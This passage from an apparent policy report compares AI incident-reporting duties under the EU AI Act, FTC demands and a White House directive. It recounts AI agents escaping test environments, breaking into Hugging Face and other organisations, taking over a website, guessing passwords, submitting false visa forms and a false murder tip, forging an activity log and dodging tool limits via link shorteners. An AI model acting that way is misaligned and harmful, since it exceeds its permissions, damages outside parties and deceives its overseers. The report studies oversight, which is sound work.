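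None of this has been proved. To win, the state will need evidence of what OpenAI knew about its agents before the attack. The lawsuit lets it demand internal records and question staff under oath, but Bonta filed it almost four months after OpenAI's announcement, and six months after the company first noticed irregular activity.

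## The EU AI Act and the first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to one regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, two months before California passed SB 53.

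### Two separate duties

Article 55 of the Act sets out the duty that applied to OpenAI. The provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", normally its developer, must "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". Systemic risk means that a model is capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the duty began on 2 August 2025.

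Developers covered by Article 55 must keep track of and document serious incidents as well as report them, so a developer that fails to track them is already in breach. An American carmaker, by contrast, does not have to send early warning data that it never gathered.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to a national authority in the country where the incident happened. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

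The delay does not change Article 55, but it may reduce what model developers know about incidents. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model, and the tool rejects every applicant over 50. Until December 2027, the company does not have to report this under Article 73, so OpenAI may never learn of it and would then be unable to report it.

Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. An incident is serious if an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

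This definition is much wider than California's in one respect. A single death qualifies, even if the AI contributed only indirectly, and the definition doesn't require a loss of control or a catastrophic risk. But it has no equivalent of California's category for models that deceive their developers.

The law firm DLA Piper says that companies have criticised many of the terms as vague. For example, if an AI agent breaks into a server and copies files without damaging anything, it is unclear whether that counts as serious harm to property. The Commission has drafted guidance on the definition, but Freshfields, another law firm, points out that the draft applies only to the duty in Article 73, which the EU has postponed. Developers whose duty has already started therefore got less help.

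### The code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days for the reports that Article 55 requires "without undue delay". A developer that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with Article 55. The table compares the code's deadlines for a first report with those in Article 73.

| Type of harm | Code of practice | Article 73 |
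|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, a model copying out its own weights, or a cyberattack | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread |

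The cybersecurity row matters most for the incidents of 2026. The Act's four outcomes do not mention cyberattacks, but a developer that has signed the code would find it hard to argue that a serious cyberattack is of no interest to the AI Office.

The code's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this only on 21 July, when it announced its models' role in the breach, its first report was due by 26 July, compared with 5 August under California's rule. However, a developer that is slow to search its logs delays its own deadline.

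The first report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, and the developer's response and recommendations. The developer must also record anything it does not yet know, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

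The final report must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs to the model, what the model did, and which safeguards failed. This is far more than the "short and plain statement" that California requires. The report must also cover any related patterns that the developer found in its monitoring after release, such as data on near misses. But the code requires this data only as background to a serious incident, so developers do not have to report a near miss on its own, even if the model nearly caused a disaster.

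Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral among the first signatories. Anthropic has also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation.

Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to report serious incidents because the Act itself requires it. Under Article 55, a developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Such a developer has no fixed reporting deadline, so if it reported a cyberattack after three weeks, the Commission would have to argue that three weeks was an undue delay.

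### What the Commission can do

The duty to report existed for a year before the Commission could enforce it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.

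The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. Article 101 of the Act applies the same maximum to a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request.

The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, sets a much lower maximum fine for a misleading answer than for breaking its main duties, so a platform that had broken those duties might hide the evidence and risk the smaller fine. The AI Act removes that incentive.

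Ignoring a request carries less immediate risk. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, companies are legally obliged to answer, but the Commission can fine a company for not answering only after sending a second request. This protects a company that missed or misunderstood the first request, but it also gives a stalling company more time.

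The Commission can evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. An evaluation could show whether a model can break out of a sandbox, but not what 1,200 of OpenAI's agents did in June and July. For that, the AI Office depends on the logs and internal messages the company hands over. Articles 91 to 93, which set out the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, do not let it copy records at a company's premises, although the Digital Services Act does.

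Its power over the market is also less useful when an incident happens in testing. California's DMV hurt Cruise badly by suspending its permits because Cruise had cars on the road, but a model that exists only on a developer's servers has no sales to suspend. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026) that a developer could also say it had shut down the model and was using a different one.

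Staffing is also a problem. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### The reports that OpenAI did not send

In September 2026 independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. The researchers said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' claims.

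A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report on RubyGems or on the German-language website that its agents took over as a message board. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since the Hugging Face breach, which it did report, was the worst of the three.

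That reading is easier to defend than Honda's reading of "notice". Nobody died in either of the unreported cases, and if OpenAI's account is right, RubyGems suffered no serious harm. Euractiv treats the missing RubyGems report as a breach of the rules, but acknowledges that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI's reading is harder to defend in the case of the German website, because its agents took over somebody else's property, although the damage may have been slight.

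This episode also shows an advantage of the European system. Incident reports to the AI Office are confidential, but the Commission was willing to say whether OpenAI had filed one. In California, where reports are also confidential, the public doesn't know whether any developer has filed one. Such disclosure lets researchers who find an incident learn whether the developer reported it, while the report's contents stay confidential.

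OpenAI responded to the wider criticism in mid-September by disclosing more cases in which its models had behaved unexpectedly. It also announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

### The requests for information

The Commission used its new powers for the first time in the last week of August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that it wrote to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv, the figure of 30 refers to requests about copyright and training data. Safety drew most of the attention, but questions about safety and security went to a smaller group, the developers of the "most advanced" models.

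Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not name any developers at the time, but said that some had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. In October she confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

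OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Accounts differ on the date. Inside IT treats the requests to the two companies as part of the August batch, while *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Commission sent them in October. The Commission may have sent a general round of requests in August and a second round, about the breaches, in October.

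Anthropic's case began at the end of July, when the company disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity testing and gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Google made a similar disclosure in September, saying that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed passwords, treating the companies as if they were part of the test.

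The safety requests covered three subjects:

- **Security.** The AI Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model.
- **Outside evaluation.** It asked how much access developers give to external testers, and what they do with the testers' recommendations.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how developers watch the use of a model after release.

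From OpenAI and Anthropic it also wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

These are sensible questions, but most are about safeguards rather than incidents. As reported, they do not include a demand for a list of every time a model has escaped a test. NHTSA briefly demanded a list of unreported crashes from Tesla, and a similar list would help here. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, told Virkkunen in October that many incidents might be going unreported.

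Companies now choose how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). When the AI Office makes a formal, binding request, it decides what the developer must disclose, and a developer that leaves out an awkward fact risks a fine.

Both companies have replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law. The companies could object that any breaches happened before 2 August, when the Commission's power to impose fines began. That defence would not cover misleading answers to the requests.

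### Whether the Act covers tests

A more serious obstacle is that both breaches happened during tests. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI model before the model is "placed on the market or put into service". This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

The companies have a good case on the Act's plain wording. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. The exception for real-world testing does not obviously help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data, and neither company meant its agents to attack anyone. Scannell also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to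 say that a developer has put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. If the Act ignored everything before release, that word would have very little effect. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* reproduces a passage from the preamble that goes further, under which a developer should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. A preamble can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

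The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. On this view, a developer that sells a model in the EU, or intends to, must have assessed the risks of building and testing it, although the Act does not regulate the test itself. People familiar with the planned investigations similarly told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

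An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower version, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase" but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It is hard to find a basis for this distinction in the Act, whose exemption depends on whether the model is on the market, not on what the model does.

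The risk-assessment argument is the better one for the Commission, at least for models that reach customers, because it rests on the wording of Article 55. That argument may be enough for part of the Hugging Face case. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the month the breach began. If that put the model on the EU market, any later testing did not take place "before" release, and the exemption would not apply to it. The other model had not been released.

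The argument is weakest for a model that a developer never sells. The Act defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market, so a company that keeps its best model for its own research may not be that model's provider. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is product legislation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers exist but that the Commission must give the AI Office the political backing, resources and expertise to use them.

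### What a ruling would do to incident data

If the courts adopted Scannell's reading, developers could treat reporting of test incidents as voluntary. The breaches that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed in 2026 all happened in tests, so the AI Office would lose its claim to reports on the most informative cases so far. Developers would also have a reason to describe more of their internal work as testing. A model that writes a company's software every day while engineers measure its performance could arguably count as "in testing" for months.

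The unnamed official's reading would cover escapes that affect the EU market. The AI Office would then get the developer's account of these incidents, which is valuable, but victims can also report them, as Hugging Face did. The office would learn nothing about a model that deceived its developer but stayed within the developer's systems.

Even on the widest reading, developers would not have to report the forged activity log described at the start, because it hurt nobody and damaged no property. But the AI Office could demand a developer's risk assessments and the test records behind them, which might describe near misses that no rule requires anyone to report. The Commission would learn more from its power to request information than from developers' standing duty to report incidents, provided it knew what to ask for.

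Developers can fairly object that testing a model with its safeguards switched off is one of the main ways to find out whether it is dangerous. If every surprise in such a test could lead to a fine, a company might run fewer tests or keep less detailed records. The Commission could reduce this risk by penalising poor containment and missing reports rather than the discovery of bad behaviour.

Reporting an incident would not guarantee an independent investigation, which, as GovAI points out, the EU's rules do not require. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but warn that the Act may not cover future incidents. If the Commission fines either company, the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, where X's case over its own fine has been pending since February.

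## US federal demands: FTC orders and the White House notice

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to report incidents. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's reached systems outside their tests, federal officials had to use powers Congress created for other purposes, or simply tell companies to report. The table compares the main tools. The last tool listed covers only child sexual abuse material, but it is the only one that already brings in AI-related reports in large numbers.

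| Tool | Who has to answer | What happens to a company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | A company or person with information about a possible violation | The FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand |
| FTC study order under section 6(b) | Companies that the FTC chooses to study | The same, plus daily penalties after a notice of default |
| White House notice of 9 October 2026 | "All companies" | Nothing stated |
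| Child-abuse reporting law | Online service providers | A fine of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure, and $1 million for later ones |

Congress may eventually fill the gap. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals for frontier AI. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but none has passed. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting system. Thallam attributes the recent failures to badly built test environments rather than to models outsmarting the people overseeing them.

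### How companies contest an FTC demand

A company that receives a civil investigative demand usually negotiates over it before considering going to court. FTC rules require the company to discuss the demand with the agency's staff, normally within 14 days. Staff can drop questions, accept a sample instead of every document, or extend the deadline. If they can't agree, the company can petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand within 20 days of receiving it. A petition pauses the deadline for the disputed parts, and the Commission aims to rule within 40 days.

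Petitions seldom succeed, and they are public, so a company that files one may reveal an investigation the public didn't know about. Companies do little better in court. Under the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *United States v. Morton Salt*, courts generally enforce a demand that is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and reasonably relevant to the investigation.

In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, after finding that the agency had probably sent it in retaliation for the group's journalism. The FTC appealed. Few AI developers could easily argue retaliation, because they would need evidence that the agency was punishing them for something they had said.

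A company can negotiate and contest a section 6(b) order in much the same way. These orders suit industry-wide studies because the FTC can ask every company the same questions. But to send identical questions to ten or more companies, it normally needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law that complicated NHTSA's crash-reporting order. That threshold may be why the FTC's social media study covered nine companies and its chatbot study covers seven.

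### How long a study takes

In December 2020 the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to explain how they collected and used personal data. The companies had 45 days to answer. The FTC did not publish its staff report until September 2024.

The report included facts that outsiders would have struggled to establish, such as that some companies did not delete all of a user's data when asked. But many of the practices it described were about four years old, and it mostly referred to "some" or "most" companies without naming them, so readers often could not tell which companies were responsible. The law restricts what the FTC can publish about a company's confidential business information.

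In September 2025 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders about companion chatbots to seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers, before and after release, and how they make money from users' attention. These companies also had 45 days to respond. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings yet. If this study takes as long as the last one, the report will come out in about June 2029. The companies will probably have replaced every model it describes several times by then.

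Investigations can be faster, but they also have no fixed end. In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand about a leak of users' data and false statements ChatGPT had made about people. More than three years later, the inquiry does not appear to have produced a public case.

### The October 2026 demands

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent new demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. In each, which is more than 50 pages long, the agency asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. The agency also planned to question senior executives and to send demands to other AI organisations later. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began in the summer.

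The request for marketing materials fits the FTC's power to act against conduct that is unfair or deceptive to consumers. A model that escapes from a test has not necessarily harmed or misled a customer. But if a company advertised its models as carefully controlled while its own files recorded repeated escapes, the FTC could argue that the advertising was deceptive. The demands could therefore reveal a great deal about incidents, but the agency would be collecting that information to build a consumer protection case. It has no obligation to count the incidents or publish what it learns, and the law generally exempts material from such investigations from public records requests.

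OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Anthropic did not comment in the first press reports. On 26 October, the FTC sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify, the same day the company was pitching investors on its plan to sell shares to the public. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The company also said it was likely to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny.

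The timing gives that complaint some support, and Anthropic is the only company whose executives the FTC has confirmed it wants to question. But a spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, and OpenAI had received a demand for documents at the same time as Anthropic. Anthropic had also just disclosed that its models had filed false paperwork with the government, which would have interested most regulators.

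### The visa applications and the police tip

Both incidents happened during tests. In the first, an Anthropic model was supposed to practise filling in a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

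In the second, Anthropic had told its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The website's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

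| | False police tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 18 July | One in May, 19 in August |
| When Anthropic found it | 28 September | Late September |
| When Anthropic told the agency | 7 October | 8 October |

Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false homicide tip that its AI model had sent to Philadelphia police, and another nine to report it to them. The date of discovery comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and the date of the report from CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, but most of the delay came before Anthropic had found the tip. A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened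 the delay by at most nine days, whereas better monitoring could have shortened it by more than two months. The police called the delay in both detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Nine days was still a long time to wait before telling a police department that it had a false statement in a murder case, and each day would have mattered if a detective had been following up the tip. Anthropic may have needed some of that time to search for similar cases, but it could have warned the police first and sent details later.

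Anthropic had to search for these events because neither agency had complained. Such events can be rare. In an earlier review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three security incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Reading a few logs at random would not uncover many of them.

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes both incidents and several others. It groups the behaviour into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or payment, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-browsing tool. Anthropic considers this behaviour much less serious than the hacking incidents it disclosed in July and September, and says the cases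 found so far had minimal effects.

That judgement seems fair for the cases it describes, though the company was assessing its own incidents. The model's instructions for the web-page test were also poor. They banned logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company's account as saying they "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

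Anthropic did not name any of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The risk of exposing weaknesses is a good reason not to identify a server with a known flaw, but a weaker reason not to identify a public tip form that worked as intended. The public knows which agencies received the visa applications and the tip because officials spoke to reporters.

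### "Not optional"

The White House responded on the day of the disclosure with a statement from its Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up to work with leading AI developers. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the statement in full. The administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or "SI". The task force said that SI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called this "a critical national security obligation" and said it "is not optional".

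The statement cites no statute, and the closest it comes to a legal basis is a memorandum of understanding with frontier developers. This appears to be the accord that the White House unveiled on 29 September alongside an executive order (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). At the unveiling, the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, six developers are taking part, and the government may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself.

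A memorandum of understanding is not normally enforceable in court, and it cannot bind a company that never agreed to it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump himself called the accord "morally binding". A president also usually cannot impose a new duty on private companies without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Supreme Court established this in 1952, when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

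The Defense Production Act might have given the White House that authority, though the 9 October statement does not mention it. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the government gather information about industries important to national defence. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Act that required developers of very large models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Some lawyers doubted that the Act allowed this, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

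The statement also lacks most of what a reporting duty needs. It doesn't define an incident, so a company could not tell whether it covers a forged log that harmed nobody. It doesn't specify what a report should contain or which office should receive it. "Immediately" could mean after the event, after the first suspicion or after the end of an investigation. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement also doesn't specify how the government would enforce the requirement or penalise a company that ignored it.

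Companies may obey anyway. Hashim and colleagues describe the administration as already operating something close to an approval system for new models, so a developer has a strong reason to satisfy the task force when it has a model awaiting release, and less reason otherwise. California's DMV had similar power over Cruise, but it acted under published rules, and Cruise knew which permits it could lose. When the pressure is informal, officials can decide case by case what counts as an incident and how much to forgive.

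Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is a crime, even in a voluntary report, so a developer with an embarrassing incident would face more legal danger from a misleading report than from saying nothing. The FTC might try to penalize silence too, by arguing that a company deceived consumers if it publicly promised to report incidents and then didn't. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and helps lead the task force, is well placed to make that argument. But the FTC usually brings such cases over promises to customers, and this promise was to the government.

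Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. It is better understood as a strong request. The government has reasons to press developers to comply, and some informal means of doing so.

### What has followed the statement

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Stan reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

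The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued more detailed guidance. It is voluntary, but it defines the events that the White House left undefined. According to Hoefer, a "control incident" happens when an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. It counts even if nobody outside the developer is affected. Developers can also report near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

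This trigger is better than California's or the EU's for detecting problems before they hurt anyone. The forged activity log described at the start would very probably qualify, and nobody would have to decide whether it had increased catastrophic risk. The guidance also asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that an agent can't alter, and find the root cause before restarting the system.

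The definition still leaves room for argument. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, since the model left its practice environment for a live government website. The police tip is less clear. Anthropic could argue that the model broke no control because nobody had told it not to submit forms, or that it did break one because an invented murder tip was plainly "destructive". Because the definition depends on the developer's own rules, fewer events will count as incidents at a company with looser rules.

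The guidance excludes incidents that mainly result from an attacker's instructions, such as hidden text on a web page. The distinction helps engineers because the two kinds of incident need different fixes. However, a developer may have to work out the cause of an incident before it can classify it for reporting.

Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that the task force has since urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. That would reduce one reason for not reporting, but the agencies don't have to comply, and state attorneys general and victims could still sue. According to Hashim and colleagues, the task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

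On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance on how it expects companies to handle AI. The guidance cites the accord's call for companies to have rigorous controls and to detect and fix problems quickly (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The accord may therefore influence how prosecutors judge a company that is already under investigation for something else. But the department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, and its guidance does not create a duty to report.

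### Amazon and the reports on child-abuse material

Federal law requires online service providers that know of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes the reports to the police. AI companies now send many of these reports. OpenAI sent 75,027 in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024, as more people used its products and more of those products accepted images.

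NCMEC received more than one million AI-related reports in 2025, compared with 67,000 the year before. According to a Bloomberg investigation published in January 2026, the vast majority came from Amazon, which had scanned data it was collecting to train AI models and found matches with known abuse images. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people were using AI to make such images.

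NCMEC could do almost nothing with Amazon's reports. To investigate an image, the police need to know who uploaded it or at least where it was online, and Amazon's reports included neither. NCMEC said that AI-related reports from other companies did contain information it could pass on.

Amazon said that the data came from outside sources and that it lacked the details that would make a report useful. It said it had told NCMEC this in 2024, when it set up a separate channel for these reports so that they wouldn't overwhelm its more useful reports. It had also set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little, which produced many false alarms. It removed what it found before training its models.

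This explanation is partly convincing, because a company that finds a suspected abuse image should report it even without its address, and the separate channel was a sensible precaution. But it is hard to see why Amazon could say nothing about where the images came from. Companies that collect data from the web can record the address of each file. In 2023, Stanford researchers found suspected abuse images through LAION-5B, a public dataset that lists the web addresses of its images, and reported the addresses of the suspected images to NCMEC and its Canadian counterpart. If Amazon bought or downloaded files without their addresses, it could still have named the supplier.

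The law requires providers to report abuse material they find, but leaves most of the report's contents to their discretion. It also doesn't require them to look for such material. A developer that never scanned its training data could therefore comply without reporting anything about it. Amazon did scan its data, sent more reports than any other company, and drew the criticism.

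## How firms respond, compared across the cases

Amazon's reports contained almost nothing the police could use. Other firms reported late, blacked out text, left incidents out or refused to report. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Power used | Trigger | Main response | How the gap came to light | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | Standing duty | Written claim or notice of a death or injury | Narrow reading; data errors | NHTSA compared the reports with a separate list | $70 million penalty; outside audits |
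| Fiat Chrysler | Standing duty | Same as Honda | Faulty coding | NHTSA noticed a discrepancy | $70 million penalty |
| General Motors | Standing duty; information order | Safety defect | Late disclosure; unanswered questions | Investigations after the 2014 recall | $35 million and $900 million |
| Tesla | Standing order | Crash with the driving system on | Late reports; redaction | Dates on the reports | Open audit |
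| Cruise | Standing order | Crash with the driving system on | Left out the dragging | Another agency told the DMV | Loss of permits; about $2.1 million |
| Roche | Standing duty; inspection | Suspected side effect | Failure to assess reports | Inspectors | No fine |
| GlaxoSmithKline | Standing duty | Safety data from studies | Withheld data | Federal investigation | About $243 million |
| Device makers | Standing duty | Death, serious injury or malfunction | Late reports; missing dates | Researchers compared dates | None from the study |
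| Facebook | Standing duty | Complaint about illegal content | Counted one of two channels | Regulator checked the published count | €2 million fine |
| X, EU | Researcher access | Request from an eligible researcher | Narrow reading; fees | Commission reviewed refusals | A third of a €120 million fine, under appeal |
| Meta and TikTok | Researcher access | Request from an eligible researcher | Incomplete research tools | Researchers compared the tools with real feeds | Preliminary findings |
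| X, Australia | Information order | Notice with 31 questions | Missing answers; litigation | Blank boxes on the form | A$650,000 penalty |
| X, California | Standing duty | Twice-yearly report | Legal challenge | No hidden gap | State gave up the category rules |
| xAI | Public disclosure law | Summary of training data | Legal challenge | No hidden gap | Pending appeal |
| OpenAI, California | Standing duty; subpoena | Critical safety incident | Public account; allegedly thin answers | Hugging Face detected the attack | Pending lawsuit |
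| OpenAI, EU | Standing duty; information request | Serious incident | Reported one of three incidents | Outside researchers and reporters | Possible investigation |
| Anthropic | No federal duty; later an FTC demand | None | Disclosure after late discovery | Anthropic searched its own tests | FTC investigation |
| Amazon | Standing duty | Known child-abuse material | Reports without locations | NCMEC could not use them | Public criticism |

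Regulators can spot some gaps in the reports they receive. NHTSA could tell from the dates that Tesla's reports were late, and the Australian regulator could see which boxes X had left blank. When a firm never sends a report, someone needs another source of information to discover the omission. For Honda, that source was a list of air bag injuries, for Roche an inspection, and for OpenAI the company its models had attacked. A firm that successfully hid an incident would not appear in the table, so the table can't show how common each response is.

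### The forms of response

Reading the trigger narrowly is the easiest response, because the firm needs nobody's permission and can later say that it misunderstood. Honda did this with "notice" and X with "solely", and OpenAI may have done it with "serious incident". Each reading reduced what the company had to hand over. If firms were simply confused, some should have reported too much, but only Amazon, with its oversensitive scanner, clearly did. However, regulators rarely pursue firms for over-reporting, so such cases attract less attention.

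Regulators can word an information order so that firms have less room to read it narrowly. In a subpoena to OpenAI, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) asked about any incident in July 2026 in which the company's agents gained unauthorised access to a device, network, account or other electronic service. The definition doesn't require harm, deception or increased risk, but limiting it to July weakens the request. OpenAI's agents took over the German website in May, so the company could leave that incident out unless it was somehow related to one in July.

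A firm may miss a deadline because it is withholding information or because it is still looking for it, and a count of missed deadlines doesn't distinguish between the two. X gave the Australian regulator information late even though it already had much of it, whereas BD says its late device reports came from a search of old records.

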